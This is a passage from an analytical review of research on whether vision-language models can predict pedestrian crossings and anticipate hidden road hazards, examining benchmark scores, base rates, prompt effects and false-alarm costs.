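GPT-4V mainly struggled to perceive the scene. When asked whether the pedestrian was crossing in the frames it had been shown, it was right only 65 per cent of the time. Most pedestrians in JAAD fill less than 2 per cent of the picture, and accuracy rose with their size. The model also confused the car's movement with the pedestrian's. In one clip, a person with a bicycle stood at the roadside, and their position in the picture shifted as the car approached. GPT-4V described them stepping off the kerb and reaching the other side. A model that makes this mistake could have excellent priors about how people behave and still score badly, so the 57 per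 cent is weak evidence about those priors. Each query also took 10 to 20 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels at least 130 metres.

*OmniPredict* used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and reached 67 per cent accuracy on JAAD, again zero-shot. Its inputs were the whole scene, a close-up of the pedestrian, the bounding-box coordinates and the car's speed, according to Texas A&M University's *Can AI read humans' minds?* (2025). The project's leader says there that the system "understands why we do it", but 67 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question is not evidence of that.

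BF-PIP, introduced in *Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025), gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a continuous half-second clip and asks whether the pedestrian will be crossing about one second later. The paper reports 73 per cent accuracy. In its printed example, Gemini's stated reason for predicting a crossing is that the pedestrian has "already initiated the action". At least some of the clips may therefore have required the model to recognise a crossing instead of predicting one.

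The clips, inputs and horizons differed between these three tests, so the rising scores are not clear evidence of steady progress. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) reports 74 per cent on JAAD for GPT-4V, which had scored 57 per cent two years earlier. The prompt and the choice of clips apparently mattered at least as much as the change from GPT-4V to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

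### How many of the pedestrians crossed

None of these accuracies means much without the share of pedestrians who crossed, and a reader can work that out from the other scores. Call the share c, and write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall. The model misses a fraction 1 − R of the crossers. It finds c × R of all the pedestrians correctly, and for each of these it raises 1/P − 1 false alarms. Missed crossers and false alarms are the only possible errors, so:

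1 − A = c × (1 − R) + c × R × (1/P − 1)

c = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

BF-PIP has an accuracy of 0.73, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.69, which gives:

c = 0.27 / (1 − 1.38 + 0.72) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.80

About 80 per cent of the pedestrians in the test must have crossed, so a rule that always answers "crossing" would have scored about 80 per cent, seven percentage points more than Gemini. Rounding can't explain this, because the results for the other seven versions of BF-PIP that Zambare and colleagues tested imply that 81 to 83 per cent crossed.

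The table applies the same formula to the other JAAD results and to Pedestrian Graph+, an older model trained for the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of crossers | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (Huang and colleagues) | 57% | 83% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| OmniPredict | 67% | 66% | 65% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4V (Azarmi and colleagues) | 74% | 68% | 65% | 40% | 60% |
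| BF-PIP | 73% | 96% | 69% | 80% | 80% |
| Pedestrian Graph+ | 70% | 77% | 75% | 63% | 63% |

In Zambare and colleagues' comparison, the older models' results imply shares of 62 to 67 per cent, close to the 62 per cent expected for the JAAD pedestrians with behaviour labels. The shares would agree if all the models had been tested on the same pedestrians. BF-PIP and the models it supposedly beats probably were not, and their accuracies are not comparable.

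The two shares below 50 per cent need more caution because some researchers average precision and recall over both answers, "crossing" and "not crossing", and the formula doesn't work for such averages. Azarmi and colleagues may have done this, since their PIE results for GPT-4V imply that 37 per cent of pedestrians crossed, while those for the older models beside it imply about 28 per cent.

Gemini could distinguish pedestrians who crossed from those who did not, but it answered "crossing" too rarely for this sample. Out of every 100 pedestrians in its test, about 80 crossed, and Gemini identified 55 of them. It was also right about roughly 18 of the 20 who did not cross, whereas always answering "crossing" gets all 20 wrong. With the same success rates in a sample where 62 per cent crossed, its accuracy would be about 76 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for always answering "crossing".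 The evidence is thin, though. If each of the 126 test clips showed one pedestrian, only about 26 pedestrians did not cross, and chance alone could move the accuracy by eight percentage points either way.

### What the prompt supplies

Azarmi and colleagues measured how much the prompt affects crossing prediction. They wrote 13 versions of each kind of instruction and refined them over 40 rounds. In each round, they had ChatGPT rephrase the instructions, scored each version on 365 labelled clips from JAAD, PIE and a third dataset, and kept the best for the next round. GPT-4V scored 54 per cent when the prompt gave only its role and the question. Telling it to observe the pedestrian's posture, limbs and body direction raised the score to 62 per cent. Adding the car's speed as a number brought the score to 64 per cent, describing the speed in words brought it to 70, and stating how the speed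 had changed over a given time brought it to 72.

GPT-4V's weights did not change, so the researchers could compare it with other zero-shot models. But they used the labelled clips to choose the wording of its prompt, so the prompt gave it information about the task that came from people and data.

Prompts that named observable things, such as "posture", "movement" and "crosswalk", did well. Prompts that contained "desire", "tendency" or "feel" did worse, as did those that mentioned "objects around" or "background elements". One might expect these words to help if GPT-4V knew a lot about what people want and what objects imply about them. They may have failed because the clips rarely required such knowledge. In a clip of an adult at a crossing, nearly all the useful information comes from the person, the road and the car. A prompt tuned on such clips would lead a model to ignore other objects,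 even a ball that a child might be chasing.

Describing the car's speed produced the largest gain. As with the models trained on PIE, this raises the worry that part of the prediction is the driver's own, inferred from the car's speed. In BF-PIP, too, adding the speed raised Gemini's accuracy, from 64 to 73 per cent when a box was drawn around the pedestrian. The prompt also asked Gemini to consider whether the car was slowing down.

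Removing the box that marked the pedestrian, by contrast, made almost no difference. With neither the box nor the speed, Gemini's accuracy was 65 per cent. Perhaps most clips have one obvious candidate. Gemini may also have relied on a crude sort of prior, based more on the general situation, such as a crossing ahead with people near it, than on the individual pedestrian.

Azarmi and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that vision-language models outperform conventional models. On the PIE dataset, GPT-4V was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for PCPA and 91 per cent for PIP-Net, two models trained for crossing prediction. On the JAAD dataset, GPT-4V had the best accuracy but not the best F1 or AUC.

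Asking a model to reason in words before it answers doesn't necessarily help. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used clips from a virtual-reality experiment in which pedestrians shared a space with automated shuttles. The clips showed the pedestrian's own view, and the model had to predict whether that person would cross or yield in the next second.

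| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "yield" | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, zero-shot | 63.2% |
| The same, told to think step by step | 56.8% |
| The same, given a longer scheme for reasoning | 59.4% |
| Small network trained on CLIP's image features | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 77.7% |
| GroundVQA, fine-tuned | 78.9% |

The model answered "yield" more often with the longer scheme. The researchers suggest that reasoning in words made it rely more on expectations from language and less on the picture. If they are right, priors from text made predictions worse here because they were not about this situation.

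Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the models. GroundVQA, which was pretrained on first-person video and written questions, answered "yield" almost every time before fine-tuning but performed best afterwards, even though most of its pretraining videos show people indoors. The pretrained models could evidently learn this task well, but they needed examples of it. They had also become fast enough to be useful, as the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL took 0.12 seconds per clip.

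### Signs of a plan four seconds ahead

If VLMs bring useful priors, the benefit should appear in predictions several seconds ahead. Vinkestijn and You built GLANCE-LT for such predictions. They first compared the behaviour of pedestrians in PIE who crossed with that of those who didn't, at different times before the event. The table gives three of their findings for four seconds before the event, along with each cue's effect on the starting probability of 27 per cent, calculated with Bayes' rule.

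| Cue, four seconds before | Crossers | Non-crossers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of crossing, given the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 2.0 | 42% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 1.3 | 32% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 0.5 | 16% |

Most crossing models rely on movement towards the road, which has almost no predictive value at this range and becomes useful only in the last two seconds. Head direction is a better predictor. But even people who have turned their heads are more likely not to cross, so a model has to combine several cues.

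Turning the head is something the pedestrian does, so it is evidence of an intention and not part of a prior. The cue also fits adults better than children. According to research cited by Vinkestijn and You, more than 90 per cent of pedestrians at crossings without signals look at the approaching car before they cross, whereas the children in Thackray and Dueker's study usually looked in neither direction. A child running after a ball would still be facing the road, however. The traffic light, the crossing place and the presence of other people crossing are closer to a prior, because a driver can use them before the pedestrian has done anything.

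GLANCE-LT turns the cues into a prediction as follows. It takes eight of the usual 16 frames, marks the pedestrian with a red box in each, and tiles them into a single image. A prompt explains that the question is about two to four seconds ahead, when a crossing shows in planning more than in movement, and asks the model to check seven cues:

- whether the person faces or looks at the road
- whether they are waiting at the kerb
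- whether they are moving towards the road, along it or not at all
- whether there is a crossing, a traffic light or a junction
- whether the light is red or green for the car
- whether anyone else is crossing or about to
- how the car is moving, in a sentence that gives its speed at the start and end of the clip

The VLM is Qwen2.5-VL, with 32 billion parameters. Vinkestijn and You fine-tuned it on PIE with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of additional ones. Instead of taking the model's one-word answer, they compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible words:

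q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then combine q with p, the probability from a motion model that reads only the pedestrian's box and the car's speed:

score = β × p + (1 − β) × q

The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the motion model counts. For each horizon, the researchers chose β and the threshold for predicting a crossing on half of the test clips, then scored the model on the other half. They repeated this with 20 different splits and chose the rival models' thresholds the same way.

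The next table compares the models' AUCs. TrEP is the motion model in the combined version, VMI and PVIM are two other models without text pretraining, and ViCross is a VLM that other researchers had fine-tuned for crossing prediction. TrEP, VMI, PVIM and GLANCE-LT learned from PIE alone, so the JAAD columns test them on streets outside their training data.

| Model | PIE, 4 s | PIE, 2 s | JAAD, 4 s | JAAD, 2 s |
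|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| PVIM | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| VMI | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| ViCross, as released | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| GLANCE-LT, VLM only | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GLANCE-LT, VLM and TrEP | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

On PIE, the VLM alone does worse than two of the motion models, even when predicting four seconds ahead, where motion is supposed to be least informative. Combining it with TrEP raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.66 at four seconds and from 0.68 to 0.73 at three. The VLM therefore adds a little information that bounding boxes and speeds don't contain.

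The results on JAAD are what one would hope for from a general prior. At four seconds, the motion models fall to about the level of guessing, while the VLM still has an AUC of 0.63. But JAAD has only 59 clips that long, about 20 of them with crossers. In a sample this small, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.15 either way, so 0.63 is not clearly better than 0.56, or even 0.50. The VLM is also ahead at two and three seconds, which makes luck less likely, although the clips come from the same small set of people.

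Text pretraining alone does not explain why GLANCE-LT did better on new streets. ViCross also started from a VLM, but it ranked pedestrians in JAAD worse than guessing at every horizon. When Vinkestijn and You retrained ViCross for longer horizons, it predicted that almost nobody would cross.

### What the ablations show

Vinkestijn and You also retrained the VLM with different sets of cues in the prompt. These are the results on PIE, four seconds ahead:

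| Cues in the prompt | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Crossing place only | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Head and gaze only | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Traffic light only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Car's speed only | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| All except the car's speed | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| All seven | 0.78 | 0.55 |

The speed cue gives the model new information, whereas the other six direct it to parts of images it already has. It is also the only cue the model needs. With speed alone, the VLM had a higher F1 than with all seven cues at every horizon from one to four seconds. Some of the model's apparent skill at inferring a pedestrian's intention therefore comes from inferring the driver's, and the driver may have been slowing for that pedestrian or for a red light.

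The first row is the most relevant to whether text can supply priors. With no cues, the VLM had to rely on its pretraining, the images and light fine-tuning on a few hours of Toronto traffic, and it did only slightly better than guessing.

The model predicted crossing much better when the question included advice about where to look, which came from two researchers who had studied how people cross roads. This suggests that pretraining had not given the model a driver's expectations in a form it could readily use, since it should then have used them when asked the plain question.

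The individual rows are less reliable than they look, because each comes from a single training run. The traffic light cue alone gave an AUC of 0.77, but six cues that included the traffic light gave 0.70. Adding cues should not lower the AUC that much, so some of the differences are probably due to chance variation in training. Removing the head and gaze cue from the full prompt also did not reduce performance, even though head direction separated crossers from others well in the researchers' analysis. The researchers shrank each frame to 336 pixels square to fit the model on one processor. This leaves a distant pedestrian only a few pixels tall, so the VLM may often have been unable to tell which way a head was turned.

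### Whether the models had already seen the clips

JAAD has been public since 2016, and companies train VLMs on much of the internet. A model trained on the test clips or their labels could recall answers instead of predicting them, a problem known as contamination. Developers do train models on JAAD and similar datasets. In *PedestrianQA*, Mishra, Gangisetty and Jawahar (2026) turned pedestrian recordings into questions and answers with written reasons, and FriendliAI's *PedestrianQA All Qwen2.5 VL 3B Instruct* describes a public model for such questions about JAAD, PIE and two other datasets. Developers could also train later models on the same material unintentionally.

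Contamination probably doesn't explain the results so far. GPT-4V was often wrong about whether a pedestrian was crossing in the frames it was shown, and Gemini missed 31 per cent of the crossers, which is unlikely for a model that had memorized the labels. But the risk of contamination grows with each generation of models, so a high score on JAAD from a newer model would be hard to interpret. Testing that model on clips recorded after its training ended would rule out contamination.

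### Text, size or instructions

GPT-4V and Gemini are far larger than the older crossing models, were trained on many more images, and can follow a prompt. Any of these differences, or their training on text, could explain a better prediction.

Larger models don't consistently predict crossing better. In Azarmi and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Next beat the 3-billion version on all three datasets. But Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL did no better zero-shot with 8 billion parameters than with 2 billion. When Vinkestijn and You replaced their 32-billion-parameter model with one a quarter of the size, the F1 of the combined system changed by at most 0.02, though much of that system's performance came from TrEP.

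The effect of pretraining on images is harder to separate from the effect of pretraining on text. The small network in Li and colleagues' comparison used features from CLIP, which learned to recognise images by matching them to captions, so it isn't a control without language. A better control would start from a model such as V-JEPA 2, which learned from video alone. Researchers could fine-tune it and a VLM of similar size on the same PIE clips and compare them on JAAD. A still better test, which none of the comparisons above includes, would train three versions of one architecture, one with no pretraining, one pretrained on images only, and one pretrained on images and text.

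Two experiments that need fewer resources would also help. *Application of Vision-Language Model to Pedestrians Behavior and Scene Understanding* (2025) explores how smaller vision networks can learn from GPT-4V, and one could train the same small network with and without GPT-4V's knowledge. One could also fine-tune the same VLM on PedestrianQA's answers, with and without their written reasons. If the reasons improved predictions on new streets, that would be fairly direct evidence that a model can learn about pedestrians from text.

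People can also supply knowledge without a language model. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) gives a compact network cues about attention, position, situation and interaction, and reports better results than recent models on another pedestrian dataset, PSI 1.0. The cues resemble GLANCE-LT's list, but the researchers built them into the inputs instead of writing them in a prompt.

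These results suggest that text pretraining has helped more by making it possible to give a model expectations than by supplying them. A pretrained model can act on a sentence such as "check whether anyone else is crossing", and fine-tuning makes it considerably better. There is only weak evidence that pretraining gives a model a driver's priors about pedestrians, because plain questions got poor answers and the best results depended on the car's speed. But the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 might answer the plain question much better. Crossing clips are also a poor test of knowledge about balls and children, since a model can score well on them without using any.

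## Tests of inferring a hazard before it is visible

Pedestrian-crossing benchmarks always show the pedestrian. The closest test of the ball case, in which a child may follow a ball into the road, uses a clip that ends after the ball appears but before the child does. The model has to work out what may come next. Crundall's prediction test for drivers stopped clips at a similar point, although the pedestrian's head was already visible in his example clip.

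A test like this needs recordings marked with the times when the precursor appears and when the hazard comes into view. It also needs clips with no hazard, because otherwise a model that warns on every clip would get a perfect score. Most tests published so far have one of these features but not the other.

### Hand-written rules

The first programs to infer hidden hazards on the road used knowledge that their designers wrote down in advance, rather than learning from recordings. Lattner and colleagues took this approach in 2005, and Takahashi and colleagues did in 2016. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, the paper that introduced PR-Reasoner, gives the example of a rule that links a stopped bus to a child who might come out from behind it.

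Rules are useful because people can read and correct them, and because they work the first time the car encounters a bus. Adams was also right that a single rule, such as one telling the car to expect the child, is easy to program. But each rule covers only the situation it was written for, so a rule about buses doesn't help when a ball rolls out or a pushchair appears. Later programs stored their knowledge as a network of objects and relations, but people still had to add each new relation.

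### How PotentialRiskQA works

PotentialRiskQA, the dataset behind PR-Reasoner, contains 523 scenes filmed from the driver's position. The researchers collected them from video sites, existing datasets and their own controlled recordings. They marked when a precursor of the hazard appears, when the hazard itself becomes visible, and when a collision or near-collision occurs. The median time from the precursor to the visible hazard is 1.63 seconds. A car at 30 mph covers 22 metres in that time, which is more than its braking distance.

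The largest of the ten categories has 153 scenes with blind zones where the road layout or another driver's reaction suggests that someone is out of sight. Other categories cover falling cargo, unusual objects and sudden changes in how someone is moving. The results don't include separate figures for balls or children.

PR-Reasoner receives five frames from the two seconds before the cut and answers in five steps, starting with a description of the scene and ending with a command for the car. A second model, Qwen-VL-max, compares the answer with a reference and gives marks from 0 to 3. The researchers convert these marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

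They tested seven VLMs with 1 to 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the approximate margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval:

| Skill | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 0.349 ± 0.044 | 0.483 ± 0.050 |
| Identifying the hazard | 0.359 ± 0.094 | 0.389 ± 0.098 |
| Avoiding unsupported hazards | 0.043 ± 0.043 | 0.261 ± 0.098 |
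| Choosing a response | 0.595 ± 0.049 | 0.807 ± 0.029 |

The test set is 15 per cent of the scenes, or about 78 clips, so the maximum score for identifying hazards is 234 marks. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 84 to 91 after fine-tuning, which could easily be due to chance, but the improvement in its responses is far too large for that. All seven models improved on both measures, by an average of 0.09 for identifying the hazard and 0.38 for choosing a response. Fine-tuning therefore probably taught them something about hidden hazards, but it taught them much more about how to respond.

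### Slowing down for the wrong reason

A model can choose the right response to a hazard it hasn't identified partly because every scene in PotentialRiskQA contains a hazard. A model that always answered "slow down and keep lane" would usually be right, and fine-tuning on several hundred such scenes could easily teach it that answer. The marking penalises unnecessary braking, but braking is seldom unnecessary in scenes that people selected because something dangerous was about to happen.

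The other reason is that safety makes up only 40 per cent of the response score. Another 40 per cent depends on whether an automated system could carry out the command, and nearly half of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain came from giving more usable commands.

Slowing down without knowing why can still prevent a collision, because a child who runs out is safer in front of a slow car. The oldest pupils in Guo and colleagues' experiment seemed to do something similar near stopped buses. But a model that has only learned to slow for odd events may speed up again once a ball has crossed the road, when a child could still be following it. Such a model is also likely to slow for odd events that don't signal a hazard.

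The hazard scores may understate what the models know, because the marking compares each answer with what happened. If a model predicts a child behind a van and a cyclist comes out instead, the answer would lose marks even though it may have been sensible. The researchers report no human score on the same clips, so it isn't clear how far 0.389 is below a good driver's score.

### What the training added

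The researchers also separated the effects of the two training stages. The first used questions about general driving scenes, and the second used PotentialRiskQA.

| Training | InternVL3.5-4B, scene | InternVL3.5-4B, hazard | Qwen3-VL-8B, scene | Qwen3-VL-8B, hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.291 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| PotentialRiskQA only | 0.341 | 0.321 | 0.399 | 0.416 |
| General driving, then PotentialRiskQA | 0.401 | 0.368 | 0.483 | 0.389 |

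General driving data made both models better at describing the scene. Hazard identification improved in one model and fell slightly in the other, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. These results fit the suspicion that seeing a street accurately and knowing what it implies are different skills, and that more driving data mostly helps with the first.

Training on each of the five steps separately, as well as on the complete answer, helped both models. Qwen3-VL-8B improved most clearly at avoiding unsupported hazards, where its score rose from 0.098 to 0.261. But adding a request for a precursor to a prompt that already asked the untrained models to describe the scene lowered the same score, from 0.139 to 0.043 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.175 to 0.098 for InternVL3.5-4B. The request may have led the models to infer hazards from harmless details.

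After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B did poorly even on scenes it had trained on. The researchers published its results by category for all 523 scenes, three quarters of which were in the training set. Weighting the categories by size gives an average hazard score of 0.43, up from 0.39 before fine-tuning. In blind zones at crossings and junctions, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.29. The researchers found that the model often misjudged how the car was approaching these places, especially at higher speeds.

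Of the low-scoring answers they inspected, 80.6 per cent attached the wrong road user, place or action to the hazard. Other common mistakes were missing the precursor and matching the wrong cue to a familiar danger. The model may have learned that somebody could step out from behind a van and still identify the wrong van. Such mistakes come from vision and spatial reasoning, so a better prior would do little to correct them.

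Qwen3-VL-8B was also slow, taking 2.35 seconds to produce its full answer on a data-centre processor. The median hazard becomes visible 1.63 seconds after its precursor, so the hazard would often be in view before the model had finished answering. Faster hardware and shorter answers would help, but an answer containing only a command still took 2.02 seconds.

### The planning test and its limits

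To test whether the training improved path planning, the researchers fed the VLM's internal representation of the scene and the car's own state into a small planning network. They scored the planned paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving. The overall score was 67.1 with the VLM before fine-tuning and 71.1 after. The paths had fewer collisions and also made more progress, so more cautious driving alone doesn't explain the drop in collisions. Changing only the prompt made almost no difference.

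The gain on NAVSIM shows that the fine-tuned model's representation of traffic was more useful to a planner, but not that the planner slows for hazards that aren't yet visible, because NAVSIM doesn't test for that. The other road users in NAVSIM also don't react to the planned path.

PotentialRiskQA also has weaknesses as a measure. Three language models used experts' summaries to draft and check the reference answers, and experts reviewed only a tenth of those answers. The model that marks the answers comes from the same company as three of the seven models tested, so it might give higher marks to answers in a familiar style.

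The larger gap in the evidence about where the knowledge comes from is that all seven models were VLMs, which are also pretrained on text. According to *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), the BADAS collision predictors combine large collections of dashcam footage with video models in the style of V-JEPA 2. If a predictor without text pretraining gave a higher collision risk at the precursors in PotentialRiskQA than at similar moments without a precursor, that would be good evidence that models can learn the inference from video.

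### Road users who are mostly hidden

Recordings from a car with several cameras and laser sensors offer another way to build a test, because a road user who is hidden now may have been visible a moment earlier. Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, used such recordings to find hidden road users and rank them by how much they should affect the car's plan. Their planner outputs probabilities for where the car should be over the next few seconds. Let D be the difference between the plan made with knowledge of everybody and the plan made from a shorter list of road users. The importance of a hidden road user h is then:

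gain(h) = D(visible road users) − D(visible road users and h)

Gain is a better criterion than whether a road user is hidden alone, since a car passes hundreds of hidden people who don't affect how it should drive. A cyclist behind a wall on a side street may have a gain of nearly zero, while a lorry about to pull out of a gate ahead has a large one.

Chahe and colleagues selected 1,250 two-second scenes in which hidden road users mattered most. GPT-5, which was told what was hidden and where, wrote the reference answers. Other VLMs had to give seven facts, including the type of road user, what was hiding it and which direction it was in. Without fine-tuning, the best model, which had 72 billion parameters, averaged 44 per cent. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of the scenes, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 48 per cent and the best model reached 59. Choosing training scenes by their effect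 on the plan worked better than choosing them at random. One model averaged 54 per cent when trained on scenes chosen by effect and 41 per cent when trained on random ones.

As in crossing prediction, examples of the task therefore mattered more than model size. However, some of the improvement may come only from learning which answers are most common. Several models scored exactly what they would have by giving the same answer every time. Their scores imply that always naming the most common kind of visual clue is right 71 per cent of the time, and always giving the most common priority is right 55 per cent of the time. The best fine-tuned model scored 80 per cent on the first question and 56 per cent on the second.

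The definition of "hidden" here is also broad. It covers any road user who is less than 40 per cent visible, so a model can sometimes solve the task by recognising the roof of a car over a hedge. This is useful to a driver, but it involves seeing part of the hazard rather than inferring it from other evidence, such as a ball that suggests a child who may be completely out of sight.

### Still images from Bangladesh and the United States

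*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, October 2026) tested three small open models zero-shot on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The streets had rickshaws, roadside markets, informal crossings and buses blocking the view, which are rare in most driving data. Annotators labelled 445 images as containing a hazard, and 404 of these hazards as latent, meaning the danger was not yet immediate.

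| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | 88–89% | 88–89% | 88–89% | 89% ("yes") |
| What kind? | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw") |
| Immediate or latent? | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |

No model clearly beat a fixed answer on any of the three questions. Qwen2.5-VL named rickshaws as the main hazard in 85 per cent of the images, although they were the main hazard in only 41 per cent. InternVL3 recognised none of the 58 hazards that the annotators considered most severe. The models' advice usually included at least one suitable action, such as slowing down, but matched the full set of recommended actions in fewer than 2 per cent of images.

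The timing scores probably understate the models' ability. Whether a danger in a still picture is latent or immediate is a matter of judgement, and the four undergraduates who labelled the images did not independently label the same ones. MiniCPM often answered that a risk was both immediate and latent, which may reflect confusion about the terms. Still, the models showed little sign of being able to judge, as the ball example requires, that nothing is wrong yet but something soon may be.

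Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *INSIGHT*, studied the simpler question of where in an image a driver should focus. One person looked at each of 1,000 images from an American driving dataset for up to five seconds and marked the area most likely to become dangerous. After fine-tuning on 900 of these images, Qwen2-VL had a typical error of about 48 pixels in images 1,280 pixels wide.

The reported error before fine-tuning was about 750 pixels, but this is not a fair comparison because the models probably gave no usable coordinates. Two models of different sizes had exactly the same error before fine-tuning, and it was close to what one would get by pointing to the top left-hand corner every time. The fine-tuned model's accuracy is still impressive, but like eye tracking in human drivers, it doesn't show what the model or driver expects to see at that location. Every image also had exactly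 one marked hazard, so the model was never tested on whether it could recognize a scene without one.

### When a warning is a false alarm

The skill also includes knowing when not to expect a hazard. But a warning can be justified even if no hazard appears. On the illustrative figures used earlier, about nine balls in ten roll out without a child following, and drivers are still right to slow for them. A test that counted slowing in those nine cases as a false alarm would penalise good drivers.

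The most reliable way to measure false alarms is with clips that people agree contain no sign of danger. For *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 259 such videos, 105 of them from ordinary driving, and 481 that lead to an accident. They discarded any candidate safe clip with even a marginal hazard. Each model watches a video as a series of short overlapping windows and decides in each one whether to warn. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe videos in which the model warns at least once.

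Under the strictest score for the dangerous videos, a model's first warning must name the right danger, come no earlier than the first visible sign of it, and come at least a second before the accident. None of the 13 models met this standard in more than 20 per cent of the videos. Models that caught more accidents also raised more false alarms (correlation 0.64). In homes, where a danger such as a baby climbing out of a crib looks unlike normal activity, some models caught a fair number of dangers with few false alarms. In driving they warned almost indiscriminately, perhaps because the seconds before a crash look much like ordinary traffic.

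*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) mixed 252 crash videos, cut just before the crash, with 250 videos of normal driving. People identified the dangerous clips almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, scored 0.69, while answering "danger" every time would have scored 0.67. The 11 models with reported false-alarm rates wrongly flagged 34 to 42 per cent of the normal clips.

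### What constant braking would cost

Gemini's results imply that it gave warnings for roughly 70 per cent of the dangerous clips and 42 per cent of the normal ones, so the likelihood ratio of its warning is only about 1.7, compared with an assumed 1,000 for the ball. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, a car that slowed for such weak warnings on a residential street would accumulate about 33 hours of delay for each collision with a child that it prevented. Slowing for balls adds about four minutes of delay per collision prevented.

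The normal clips lasted 3.5 seconds on average, so a 42 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a warning roughly every eight seconds. If each warning delayed the car by two seconds, a journey at 30 mph would take about a quarter longer. Luo and colleagues chose clips on which models disagreed, so the rate in everyday driving may be lower. A car that keeps braking for no visible reason also surprises the driver behind, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that people come to distrust systems with frequent false alarms. A person who has learned to ignore the warnings will also ignore correct ones, such as the warning about the ball.

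Caution about every hidden space has a similar drawback. Chahe and colleagues explain that planners that assume the worst about each blind spot can guarantee safety under their assumptions, but may hardly move in a dense city. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem with robots in *Don't Fool Me Twice*. They prompted a VLM every four seconds to list anything nearby that might disturb a robot's movement. Over 40 seconds it listed 30 to 40 things, only one of which was the real cause of the disturbance. Some of the others may have been reasonable guesses, but a robot that steered around all of them would spend most of its time on detours.

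### Why models raise false alarms

Part of the cause is that models often judge danger from how a scene looks and make little use of what happens in it. When Luo and colleagues shuffled or reversed the frames of their crash clips, the average F1 hardly changed. A model that ignores the order of events cannot tell a ball rolling into the road from one rolling out of it. In one of their examples, a model classified a normal lane change as dangerous because the road might be slippery, though nothing in the clip suggested this. In another, a car ahead braked suddenly and the model classified the scene as safe because nobody had crashed yet.

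Priors can cause false alarms too. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examined a VLM that checked construction sites for collision hazards. The model raised 263 false alarms about objects that were far apart. In 154 of these cases, its internal states correctly represented the objects and the distance between them, but it answered that the scene was dangerous. It had apparently learned that such objects are usually dangerous together, and this prior outweighed the visual evidence. A driving model with a strong prior that children follow balls might make the same mistake when a ball is lying behind a tall fence.

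Poor images can push errors in either direction. In June 2026, Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to compare 2,000 road images with short phrases such as "a cyclist in the lane" and "a clear lane ahead":

hazard score = best match with a dangerous phrase − best match with a safe phrase

A positive score counts as a hazard. Richards then degraded the images in seven ways and found that the verdict changed in 14.4 per cent of cases on average. Motion blur changed 24.2 per cent of CLIP's verdicts, mostly from hazard to no hazard. Covering part of the image created a hazard verdict in 15.3 per cent of cases and removed one in 2.5 per cent.

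The last result probably occurred because a blank patch makes an image look less like a clear road, rather than because CLIP was cautious about what might be behind the patch. CLIP had no way to account for what the patch concealed, and the phrases described only visible things.

### The largest models, and a better test of the ball

Most of these studies used small models, partly because they take little compute to fine-tune. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, November 2026) tested six much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on 925 clips of accidents and ordinary scenes, mostly from dashcams. The models received five seconds of video at a time and output whether to warn and how high the risk was. Three people made the same judgments for 180 of the clips.

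Vasileva measured how often a viewer rated the risk higher half a second after the hazard began than one second before it, counting ties as half. People scored 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.06 lower, level with the weakest of the three people, and the other four models scored 0.14 to 0.18 lower. Some models warned too often and others too rarely. One second before the hazard began, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57 per cent of clips, compared with 25 per cent for people. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned in only 19 per cent of clips, compared with 84 per cent for people.

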